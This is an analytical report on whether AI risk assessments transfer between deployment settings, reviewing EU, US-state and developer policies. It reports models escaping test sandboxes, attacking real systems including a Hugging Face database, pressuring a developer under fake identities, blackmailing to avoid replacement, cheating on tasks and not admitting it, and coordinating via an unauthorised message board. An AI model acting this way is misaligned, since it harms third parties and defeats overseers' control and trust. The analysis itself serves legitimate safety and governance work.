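Release-focused estimates describe a product that customers can use. In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on cyber tasks without their usual guardrails. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that the public never had access to either version. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

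A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model got onto the internet and published test results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. A rating for the public version of Sol wouldn't have covered either case, however accurate it was for customer use.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models did not have to escape their test environment, because the outside evaluator's environment had an open internet connection by mistake. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic had been monitoring its internal agents, but this monitoring largely did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

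AISI, by contrast, deliberately provided internet access in its July test. OpenAI explains that this let the agents download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The instructions named the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used fake identities and pressured a real software developer.

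The agents in the test had internet access and no cyber filters, which partly explains why they attacked real targets. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising under those conditions. But AISI attributed all 19 actions to two of the seven models tested, so the setting was not the whole cause. Calculating a rate for any model would also require the number of runs it had.

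Anthropic argues that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and run thousands of times. Its new rules for testers don't apply to customers who use safeguarded models such as Fable 5. This exemption is reasonable if the question is how often the behaviour occurs. However, Anthropic also warns that agents often look for another way when a task can't be completed as intended. An electricity company's agent is in a similar position when its repair software keeps rejecting its work, even though it isn't being evaluated.

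Testing can distort estimates of capability as well as propensity. AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a cheating rate of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and the models didn't reliably report it when asked. A model that cheats may get credit for a skill it lacks, so its capability score can overstate how well it would do a task without cheating. The score can also understate the risk from what the model will try.

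### Rare behaviour at scale

In the earlier example, a model produces a harmful output once in ten million queries. A test of 100,000 queries has only a 1 per cent chance of showing it even once. A billion queries to a service would produce it 100 times on average, and the 133 million contractor exchanges about 13 times.

A test of 100,000 queries gives little assurance about a service that handles a billion. If none of the test queries produces a given output, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 0.00003 per query. At that limit, the service would still produce the output about 30,000 times. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an output with a probability of 0.0000001 per query, the developer would need about 30 million test queries.

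*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast rare model behaviours from smaller samples. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a thousand harmless answers and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be far too small to show up in ordinary testing, but for a specific harmful answer, researchers can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

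The forecast uses only the largest elicitation probabilities in the sample. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of rare floods from short records, suggests how the largest value grows as the sample gets bigger. If p is the typical largest probability among n queries, then approximately

−ln(−ln p) = a + b × ln n

This is a straight line, so the researchers can fit a and b to the test queries and extend the line to larger n. In the following invented example, every tenfold increase in queries halves −ln p:

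| Number of queries | −ln p | Largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.0000001 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.14 |

A developer who tries 1,000 queries once each will probably see no harmful behaviour, yet the line predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce it about one time in seven. Once somebody finds and shares that query, the original average over all queries no longer describes the risk.

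Jones and colleagues found that their method could predict behaviours such as help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A test of 100,000 queries could therefore support a forecast for 100 million, but a forecast for a billion would go beyond the range they checked. The test queries also have to resemble the real ones. If hospital staff ask kinds of questions that no tester thought of, the forecast doesn't cover the hospital's actual use.

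A company that runs forty agents together can't work out the chance of a joint failure by testing one of them alone, because their actions aren't independent. In an investigation published in August 2026, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the Hugging Face attack after agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. If each agent had independently had a 1 per cent chance of joining, about 12 would have joined.

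### Recognising a test

Some models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional office where it could try to avoid replacement by blackmailing a company executive. It chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that the situation was a test. The researchers didn't control which of these the model believed, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

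A 2026 experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence of cause, though for an unusual model. As thezvi describes it, researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 in a way that taught it to cheat for high scores, then gave it programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly. The model cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the task as a test of cheating, and it often reasoned that it was expected to be honest. The same change made little difference to the model before this training. In two other tests, though, the model still cheated after being told that it was being tested for cheating.

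Ordinary models show some of the same awareness. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 mentioned being in a test more often than earlier models did, and that it sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have undermined its main conclusions, because internal use revealed little misconduct that was new or frequent, and because some tests used real company code and the model seemed to have trouble telling them from normal work. That argument is fairly good for coding at Anthropic, but weaker for a government office or a substation, where nobody has made the same comparison.

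Anthropic's July incidents suggest that a model can act more dangerously when it believes it is being tested, so this belief doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, then came across evidence of the real internet. Anthropic suspects that they interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation. If so, that belief made them more reckless with real systems. An electricity company's agent could make the same mistake if the live repair software looks like a training exercise.

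No standard allowance can correct a test result for the model's awareness of being tested, because the direction of the error depends on what the model infers the testers want. In a hacking exercise, for example, it may reasonably infer that they want it to hack.

### What stayed the same

Many results barely changed between settings. Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94 per cent and Mythos 5 to 97.09 per cent, a difference within the margins of error. The extra filters had no visible effect on these responses, although Anthropic infers that they made a tenfold difference to one kind of cyber task.

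Results depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service gives its model. With a near-final version of the prompt for Anthropic's own chat service, Fable 5's rate of harmful responses fell by about half, from 3.06 to 1.49 per cent, but the share of harmless requests that it refused rose from 0.01 to 0.49 per cent. A customer who connects to the model directly and writes its own instructions may not get the same results as the chat service.

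Before Mythos 5 was released, Anthropic's testers had also found a kind of failure that occurred later. In June, the company wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, but that it had seen little misconduct on the model's own initiative. During the July incidents, the models appeared to pursue the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic's preliminary investigation identified recklessness as one of two main causes. Anthropic had described both causes in earlier system cards.

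Anthropic's forecast covered the kind of failure but not how often it would happen or how much harm it would do, so it is weak support for reusing a numerical estimate. The later events were also tests, and Anthropic was comparing its own forecast with its own account of incidents it was still investigating. But predicting the kind of failure is useful. A customer who read in June that Mythos 5 might act recklessly to finish a task had good reason to restrict what the model could access.

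### From behaviour to catastrophe

A measured ratio between two models or settings seldom equals the ratio between their catastrophic risks. Suppose an agent's unsanctioned attacks become 4.6 times as frequent, as in AISI's comparison of Astra with Sol, and nothing else changes. A company's total catastrophic risk rises by a factor of 1.36 (0.9 + 0.1 × 4.6) if these attacks previously accounted for 10 per cent of it, and by a factor of 4.24 if they accounted for 90 per cent. AISI's simulation can't determine this share, because it depends on the company's other dangers.

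The calculation also assumes that the additional attacks are as likely as the old ones to become catastrophic. None of the 19 actions in the July test became catastrophic. They are direct evidence that the models could act against real people outside their assignment, but they give almost no information about what fraction of such actions would bring down a power grid. The electricity company needs its own network plans and the later branches of its event tree to estimate that fraction.

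Risk categories can hide behavioural differences. Anthropic uses two tiers for cyber risk, and the upper tier is for models that can carry out novel cyber operations completely on their own. It puts Mythos 5 in the lower tier, although the model scored 88.4 per cent on the Firefox test. Anthropic still added the new filters before general release because it thought the model's performance justified them, which a user could not learn from the tier alone.

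Recorded misuse doesn't follow capability closely either. In a September report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which attackers can obtain more easily than Mythos 5. If a restricted model is ten times as useful to an attacker but a widely available one reaches a thousand times as many attackers, the weaker model could easily contribute more harm. We can't tell from these selected cases how much each model contributed to the harm, since Anthropic may have missed others and the number of users differs greatly between models.

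## What laws and developer policies require

Under current laws and policies, the developer nearly always decides whether an old risk assessment still applies when a deployment setting changes. The usual reason for a new assessment is a change to the model. For each law or policy, the electricity company needs to know what the assessment covers (a model, a system, a deployment or a whole company), which events require a new one, and how much of the old one the developer may reuse.

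### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes the Code as a guide to showing compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The chapter covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to be one. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

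Under the Code, providers assess models. The chapter doesn't apply to AI systems as such, but recital (b) says an assessment should include the model's foreseeable surroundings: the system's architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing power available when it runs. "Model" also covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and their counterparts with few or no safeguards. A provider that sells a filtered chat product to the public and an unfiltered version to selected partners therefore can't assess only the chat product.

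The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes several features of the electricity company's plan, such as access to critical infrastructure and the level of human oversight. Providers must also test a model with tools comparable to those in its expected use. They base the expected use on the integrations they plan and those they know of for similar models, unless they can rule out similar use of their own model. A developer that knows power companies already run agents on similar models would therefore have to test its model with comparable tools, not only in a chat window.

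Before putting a model on the market, a provider must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they aren't. Measure 1.2 lets the provider avoid duplicating parts of the model's earlier assessments "that are still appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" only as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so the provider has to judge which parts qualify. Suppose a provider gives an existing model access to a command line. Earlier measurements of what the model knows about pathogens probably still apply, but measurements of how often the filter stops dangerous requests may not if the filter was built for chat messages, because the new product also issues commands.

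The provider sends its results to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report, which has to justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. It gives five examples:

- A condition has come about that the provider had listed in advance as one that would invalidate the justification.
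- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per task.
- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, for example because test results turn out to be a poor guide to behaviour outside the test.

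Incidents involving other companies' models can count, because a "similar" model is any model the provider assumes is materially similar, based on the information it has. If one developer's agent breaks into a real company's systems, another developer with a comparable model may have to revisit its own report.

An update requires a full assessment, though the provider again doesn't have to repeat the parts that are still appropriate. If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Otherwise it should finish within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. For its most capable models, the provider must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the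 model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the provider has identified.

The list of invalidating conditions resembles the conditions of use that the NRC attaches to its generic findings, but reactor owners can look up the NRC's conditions, whereas an AI provider gives its list to the AI Office. The provider has to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only if a summary is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the electricity company could break one of the conditions without having seen it.

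### Similarly safe models

The Code also lets a provider lean on the assessment of a different model. For a given risk, a new model may count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it passes three tests:

- The provider foresees no materially different scenario in which the new model would cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
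- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect a material increase.

The reference model must normally have passed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. A model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also be used as the reference, even if nobody assessed it under the Code. In both cases, the provider must have good information about the reference model and no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception for older models probably matters little at the frontier, because the newest models score well above any model on the market then.

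The main benefit of similarly safe status is that the provider doesn't need to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, which is normally required in addition to the provider's own testing. The provider also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the reference model later loses its own status, the provider has six months to find another reference or to complete everything it skipped.

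This is a form of relative capability assessment, the practice of inferring a new model's risk from an older model's. The argument is that if the old model's risk was acceptable and the new model can't do more harm than the old one, the new model's risk is acceptable too. Comparing two scores is much easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The comparison can also be accurate despite errors that would invalidate an absolute estimate. If a test scores both models 10 points too low, the difference between their scores is still correct.

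OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes a study of models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test checks for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests understated the rate. But models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. OpenAI also warns that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. A newer model could then score better than an older one because it noticed the test, while the older one was behaving as it normally would.

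Small tests are another weakness. Suppose the old model solves 60 of 200 hacking tasks and the new one solves 66 of another 200 from the same pool. The difference is 3 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 points worse to 12 points better. To narrow that interval to 3 points either side of the estimate, the provider would need about 1,800 tasks per model. The Code tells providers to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error, but a "negligible" difference on a lightweight benchmark may be smaller than the benchmark can detect.

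Small differences can also accumulate. If a provider accepts models that score up to 2 points above their reference, and each accepted model becomes the reference for the next, the tenth model could score 20 points above the original even though every comparison stayed within the limit. Keeping the original reference would limit the total to 2 points. The Code requires a reference model to have completed the full assessment. This should prevent this buildup if a model that used the exemptions doesn't qualify as a reference, but the text isn't explicit about whether it does.

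Equal capability doesn't guarantee equal risk. A new model might match the old one on every benchmark but cost a tenth as much and attract ten times as many users, or come with a command line that the old one lacked. The benchmark test would not detect either change. The provider would have to identify them when considering new scenarios and other reasons to expect a higher risk, which requires much more judgement than comparing benchmark scores.

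### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), signed on 29 September 2025, requires a large developer to publish a company-wide framework for handling catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer's report includes the catastrophic risk assessments made under its framework. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that developers who already disclose the required information in a system card or model card don't need to write it up again.

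SB 53 also covers a developer's own use of its models. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This requirement sets a schedule for reporting assessments but doesn't list events, such as giving an internal agent new permissions, that would require an assessment.

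New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine calls these laws and California's "substantially harmonized" and expects the three to work as a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. According to Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois, like California, require large developers to publish a framework and revisit it at least once a year. Both states also give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois, like California, requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model.

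Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that SB 315 doesn't define "substantially", which leaves room to dispute which changes to a model require a new report. Retraining a model for months presumably modifies it substantially. But a developer that only connects the model to a new tool that can run commands on customers' servers could argue that it has changed a product and not the model. The EU Code lists access to additional tools as grounds for an update, so the same change could require a new assessment in Europe but no new report in Illinois.

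Illinois requires the transparency report to state the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on them. These are the closest thing in the law to conditions of use. If the report listed a restriction such as "not for unsupervised work on critical infrastructure", the electricity company would know that its plan falls outside the uses the developer intended, but not whether the developer's risk estimate depends on the restriction or how much the risk rises without it.

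SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a first for an American state. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

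This audit assesses the company. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, how good its internal controls and governance are, and where it has materially deviated from the requirements. An auditor who does all this well could still pass a developer whose risk estimate is wrong, or right only for a setting that few customers have. But the audit could catch gaps like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because auditors ordinarily check whether a control works everywhere it is supposed to.

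Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process in which Illinois can designate federal requirements as equivalent to its own or stricter, so that a developer who meets them also meets the corresponding Illinois duty. Compliance under this process does not show whether a risk estimate made for one setting fits another.

### What developers do

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' safety policies commonly state when and how often the developers will evaluate their models, for instance during training, before deployment and afterwards. The policies differ in what they treat as one case.

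Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports and a system card for each new model. The Risk Reports of February and August 2026 assess several models and the company's own use of them. Between these reports, Anthropic also issues updates for particular models, as it did for Mythos Preview in April. A system card can refer to the Risk Report instead of repeating the whole argument, as the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 does for alignment risk.

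This way of reporting is efficient and makes changes easier to see. But it also applies conclusions about the models in the Risk Report to a later model, so any mistake in the report carries over. For example, a reader who had relied on a card that pointed to the February rating for biological and chemical risk would have needed to find Anthropic's correction. A card that refers to another document should therefore state which facts about the new model would make the reference invalid.

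OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. During research, OpenAI contains the model in isolated environments. Once the model is deployed internally, employees can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code and infrastructure, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. For external deployment, OpenAI adds protection against misuse by the public.

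Of these policies, OpenAI's comes closest to assessing each deployment setting, since the same model gets a new review when its access and users change. But the stages are so broad that helping a student with an essay and running an agent overnight at a power company both count as external deployment, although these uses differ more than many internal and external uses do.

Within its research operation, OpenAI sometimes assesses risk for units much smaller than a model. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused many workloads that could run code or reach the internet and assessed each one before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It applied the strictest controls to Astra and other cyber work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should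 have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, although OpenAI calls this an aspiration. A developer can evidently assess risk below the level of the model when it controls the environment and can stop the work.

OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, bases its requirements on capability instead. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

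OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the EU. Risk assessments under this framework can draw on "insights from other deployed models" and on monitoring after release, so OpenAI can use experience with one model to judge another. According to the summary in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will revise a model's report if further training changes its capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

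The framework defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes autonomous conduct that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. An accidental regional blackout caused by an agent misreading an instruction isn't such a crime. OpenAI's assessment therefore covers that accident only if its staff read "reliably direct" broadly enough to include it, and the electricity company can't assume that they do.

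Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also bases its requirements on a model's capabilities. The September 2025 version requires a safety case review before the external launch of a model that reaches a "critical capability level". Google DeepMind extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the levels for advanced AI research, because such models could cause harm even if they are never sold. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee discussed internal deployment and pre-release evidence in its November 2026 report *Guardrails for growth*, but committee reports don't bind developers.

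| Regime | Unit | Main triggers | What the developer may reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Model, with its foreseeable surroundings | Release, a material change in the model or its use, an incident, or six months for the most capable models | Earlier work that is still appropriate, and in part the assessment of a similar model |
| California's and Illinois's laws | Model and company | A new or substantially modified model, and a yearly review of the framework | A system card with the required information |
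| Anthropic | Several models together, then each new model | A periodic report or a release | The latest Risk Report |
| OpenAI | Model at each stage, and some training workloads | Moving to the next stage | Experience with other models |

### Changes after release

Suppose the electricity company first uses the model only in a chat window, then six months later gives it command-line access and a password and has it work overnight. The developer hasn't changed the model, so under the state laws it has no new or substantially modified model to report on. The electricity company doesn't have to report either, because it is not a frontier developer. If the developer were OpenAI, the model would have passed its review for external deployment before the electricity company bought it.

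The EU Code treats a material change in a model's integrations as grounds for an update, but the developer has to know about the change. Measure 10.1 requires a provider to document how its model fits into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". Providers must monitor their models after release, and the Code suggests methods such as user feedback and talks with affected groups. Neither method would reliably reveal a password that one customer's technician created. A developer that publishes its model for download would be even less likely to learn of such a change.

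Even a developer who knew about the password might have no reason to update its report. If a model has 10,000 deployments with equal risk and one customer's new permissions make its deployment twenty times as dangerous, the total risk rises by only 0.19 per cent, which is too little to count as material. If 1,000 customers make the same change, the total almost triples. Under a rule based on a model's total risk, a developer may therefore have to report a change that many customers make, but not one that greatly increases the risk at a single site.

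Other rules may apply to the company directly. The AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, including some safety components in electricity supply, and the company must still follow the rules for its power lines. But an agent that schedules repairs may not count as a safety component, even if its password gives it a way to reach the circuit breakers. That classification could depend on the company's intended use for the agent, even though the risk depends on everything the agent is able to do.

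Companies between the developer and the user create a similar problem. A software vendor might buy access to a model, add its own tools, remove an optional filter and sell the result to forty utilities. The developer assessed the model with the filter, and each utility knows only its own installation. Only the vendor knows what changed for all forty. The Code recognises that it is important to cooperate with such firms and agree to share information with them, but it binds only the model providers that sign it.

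Changes can also be too small to trigger a new risk assessment. If a developer or customer makes one change a month and each raises the risk by 10 per cent, the risk is about 3.1 times as high after a year. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one will see twelve minor changes. The EU's six-month update would catch some of the accumulated increase for the most capable models, provided the developer compares the current version with the one it originally assessed.

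Finally, a model that a developer never sells can fall outside the strictest deadlines. The EU Code requires a Model Report before a model goes on the market. Until then, the provider must still assess risk continuously, but it can use lighter tests at points it chooses. California asks for summaries of internal-use assessments on a schedule that the developer can set. The state also sued OpenAI over safety in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face breach, which involved models the public could not access.

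## Should AI risk estimates be reissued for each deployment?

Existing rules mostly let the developer decide whether an old estimate still applies, and they barely cover how an individual customer uses a model. A stricter rule could require a new estimate for every deployment, or one cautious estimate per model that covers all its deployments. A compromise is to keep a common base estimate, add a short supplement for each type of deployment setting, and reissue whichever part a later change affects.

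### A new estimate for every deployment

The case for a separate estimate each time has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The risk from a deployment depends on its users, tools, safeguards and targets as well as on the model.
2. An estimate for the model alone leaves these out or assumes typical values, so it may match no actual deployment.
3. Companies and regulators make decisions about actual deployments.
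4. Therefore every deployment needs its own estimate.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the best-known argument that risk depends on context. A phishing email that urges someone to open a link before a deadline can be identical to an honest one. The malicious part is on the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They think the same applies to biological weapons, since most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work.

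Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument is weaker for accidents. Even for misuse they allow exceptions, such as a model that recites copyrighted text from memory. They also don't ask for a separate estimate for each deployment. They recommend putting defences where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners, which protect their users whichever model an attacker uses. One can therefore accept that risk depends on context and still reject the conclusion that estimates should be reissued for each deployment.

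Safety engineers come closer to accepting a new estimate for each deployment, since a safety case covers a stated setting. But they start the case long before deployment. Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. An estimate that a customer commissions on the day of installation can't supply that design history.

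*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Cullen was discussing where to put safeguards, but the point also applies to risk estimates. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, it makes little sense for ten thousand customers to measure the refusal rate separately.

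A harder objection is that a capable model can change its own setting. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The model's intelligence makes no difference to what that system can do, as long as the restriction holds. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Anyone assessing that setting on paper would have recorded "no internet access". An estimate for a deployment therefore has to include the chance that the model gets around the deployment's restrictions, and evidence about that chance comes largely from the developer's tests.

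Reissuing estimates for each deployment would also take a lot of work. If a model has 10,000 deployments and each analysis takes one person two weeks, one person would need 400 years to do them all. Customers would probably just fill in a template. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what somebody has already decided. A rule that required thousands of safety cases at once would likely produce many of this kind.

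### Small risks that add up

Separate estimates have another weakness, often called the slicing problem. Suppose a regulator allows each deployment a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. A developer has 1,000 deployments at 0.001 per cent each, so every one of them passes with a tenfold margin. If they are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 = about 1 per cent

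which is a hundred times the limit. No single analyst has made a mistake, and no single customer can see the problem.

The deployments may not be independent, since they share a model. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be lower, as in the earlier example of a hidden flaw, but the expected number would still be 0.01 a year.

Assessing risk one danger at a time can also understate the total. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five AI companies' safety policies and criticized them for having companies identify and guard against individual dangers instead of estimating the total risk to society. If twenty dangers each carry a risk just under a limit, their combined risk can be almost twenty times that limit, not counting any dangers missing from the list. The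 policies have since changed, but any policy that tests one danger at a time has the same problem.

The remedy is to put the limit on the total and treat it as a budget. Suppose the developer may cause at most a 0.01 per cent risk a year across all its deployments:

| Class of deployment | Number | Risk of each per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat services | 990 | 0.000002% | 0.00198% |
| Agents with access to infrastructure | 10 | 0.0005% | 0.005% |
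| Unused budget | | | 0.00302% |

The developer can accept six more such agents. To accept a seventh, it would have to make the existing ones safer or give something up. Nobody can yet estimate the numbers for this budget well, but even with a rough one the developer has to count its riskiest deployments. A limit on each deployment wouldn't require this.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, points out that society is accepting the combined risk from all AI companies, while discussion usually concerns one company's procedures. Ten developers with the budget above would together create a risk of about 0.1 per cent a year. Only a government or another body that sees all ten could hold the total to 0.01 per cent.

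### One estimate for each model

The opposite proposal keeps the analysis with the developer:

1. A model's dangerous capabilities go wherever the model goes.
2. Thieves may steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), or the developer may release them, so the limits of a planned deployment may not hold.
3. There are too many deployments to analyse one by one, and the customers lack the developer's evidence.
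4. Therefore the developer should publish one estimate for each model, based on the worst setting it can foresee.

Few people defend all of this explicitly, but developers who base their safeguards on capability thresholds work much this way. Narayanan and Kapoor think the underlying assumption persists partly because it is convenient. If safety were a property of the model, a developer could settle it before release, and liability would be easy to assign.

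The point about theft is sound, and it applies equally to every customer. Suppose thieves have a 1 per cent chance per year of stealing the weights, and a theft has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe. Theft then adds 0.001 per cent a year to the risk of catastrophe, however careful the electricity company is. The company can't reduce or measure this risk, so it belongs in an estimate that the developer makes once.

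Harm can also occur before a model has customers. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many proposed policies fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an internal evaluation, so a rule requiring estimates only from customers would not have covered it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If the company's retrospective judgement is right, the model was more dangerous inside the company than it would have been in the public product.

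A single worst-case estimate can't help anyone choose between deployment settings. It would give a homework helper and an overnight agent at a power company the same rating. Removing the agent's command-line access wouldn't improve its rating, so the power company would have one less reason to do it. If the worst case exceeded the limit, every customer's deployment would fail the bounding test, including those with almost no risk.

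The estimate might also understate the worst case. As Collman and colleagues stress, later users may find better ways to use or retrain the model, and a developer can't test tools its customers haven't built yet.

The developer also lacks some of the evidence, since it doesn't know whether the repair software can reach a circuit breaker. If either the developer or the customer made the estimate alone, it would leave out evidence that only the other has.

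### A base estimate with supplements

The compromise assigns each part of the estimate to the people who can make it:

1. Some factors in an estimate depend mostly on the model, and others depend mostly on the setting.
2. Many settings are similar enough for one analysis to cover them.
3. Analysts can name in advance many of the changes that would invalidate their work.
4. Therefore the developer should publish a base estimate, someone should add a supplement for each class of setting, and a stated change should lead to a new version of the part it affects.

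The EU Code of Practice and several proposals have some of these features. Caputo and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk classification at defined points from before training until after release, and to consider users' abilities and the surroundings as well as the model. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework as a precedent for dividing settings into classes. The framework provides for "use-case profiles" with guidance for sectors such as finance and healthcare.

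A supplement could be a few pages long. One for maintenance agents at electricity companies might specify which of the developer's results it relies on, which of the six factors it replaces, which permissions it covers, and when it expires. A company whose agent fits the description would check the conditions and use the result. If its agent had an extra permission, the company would analyse that permission.

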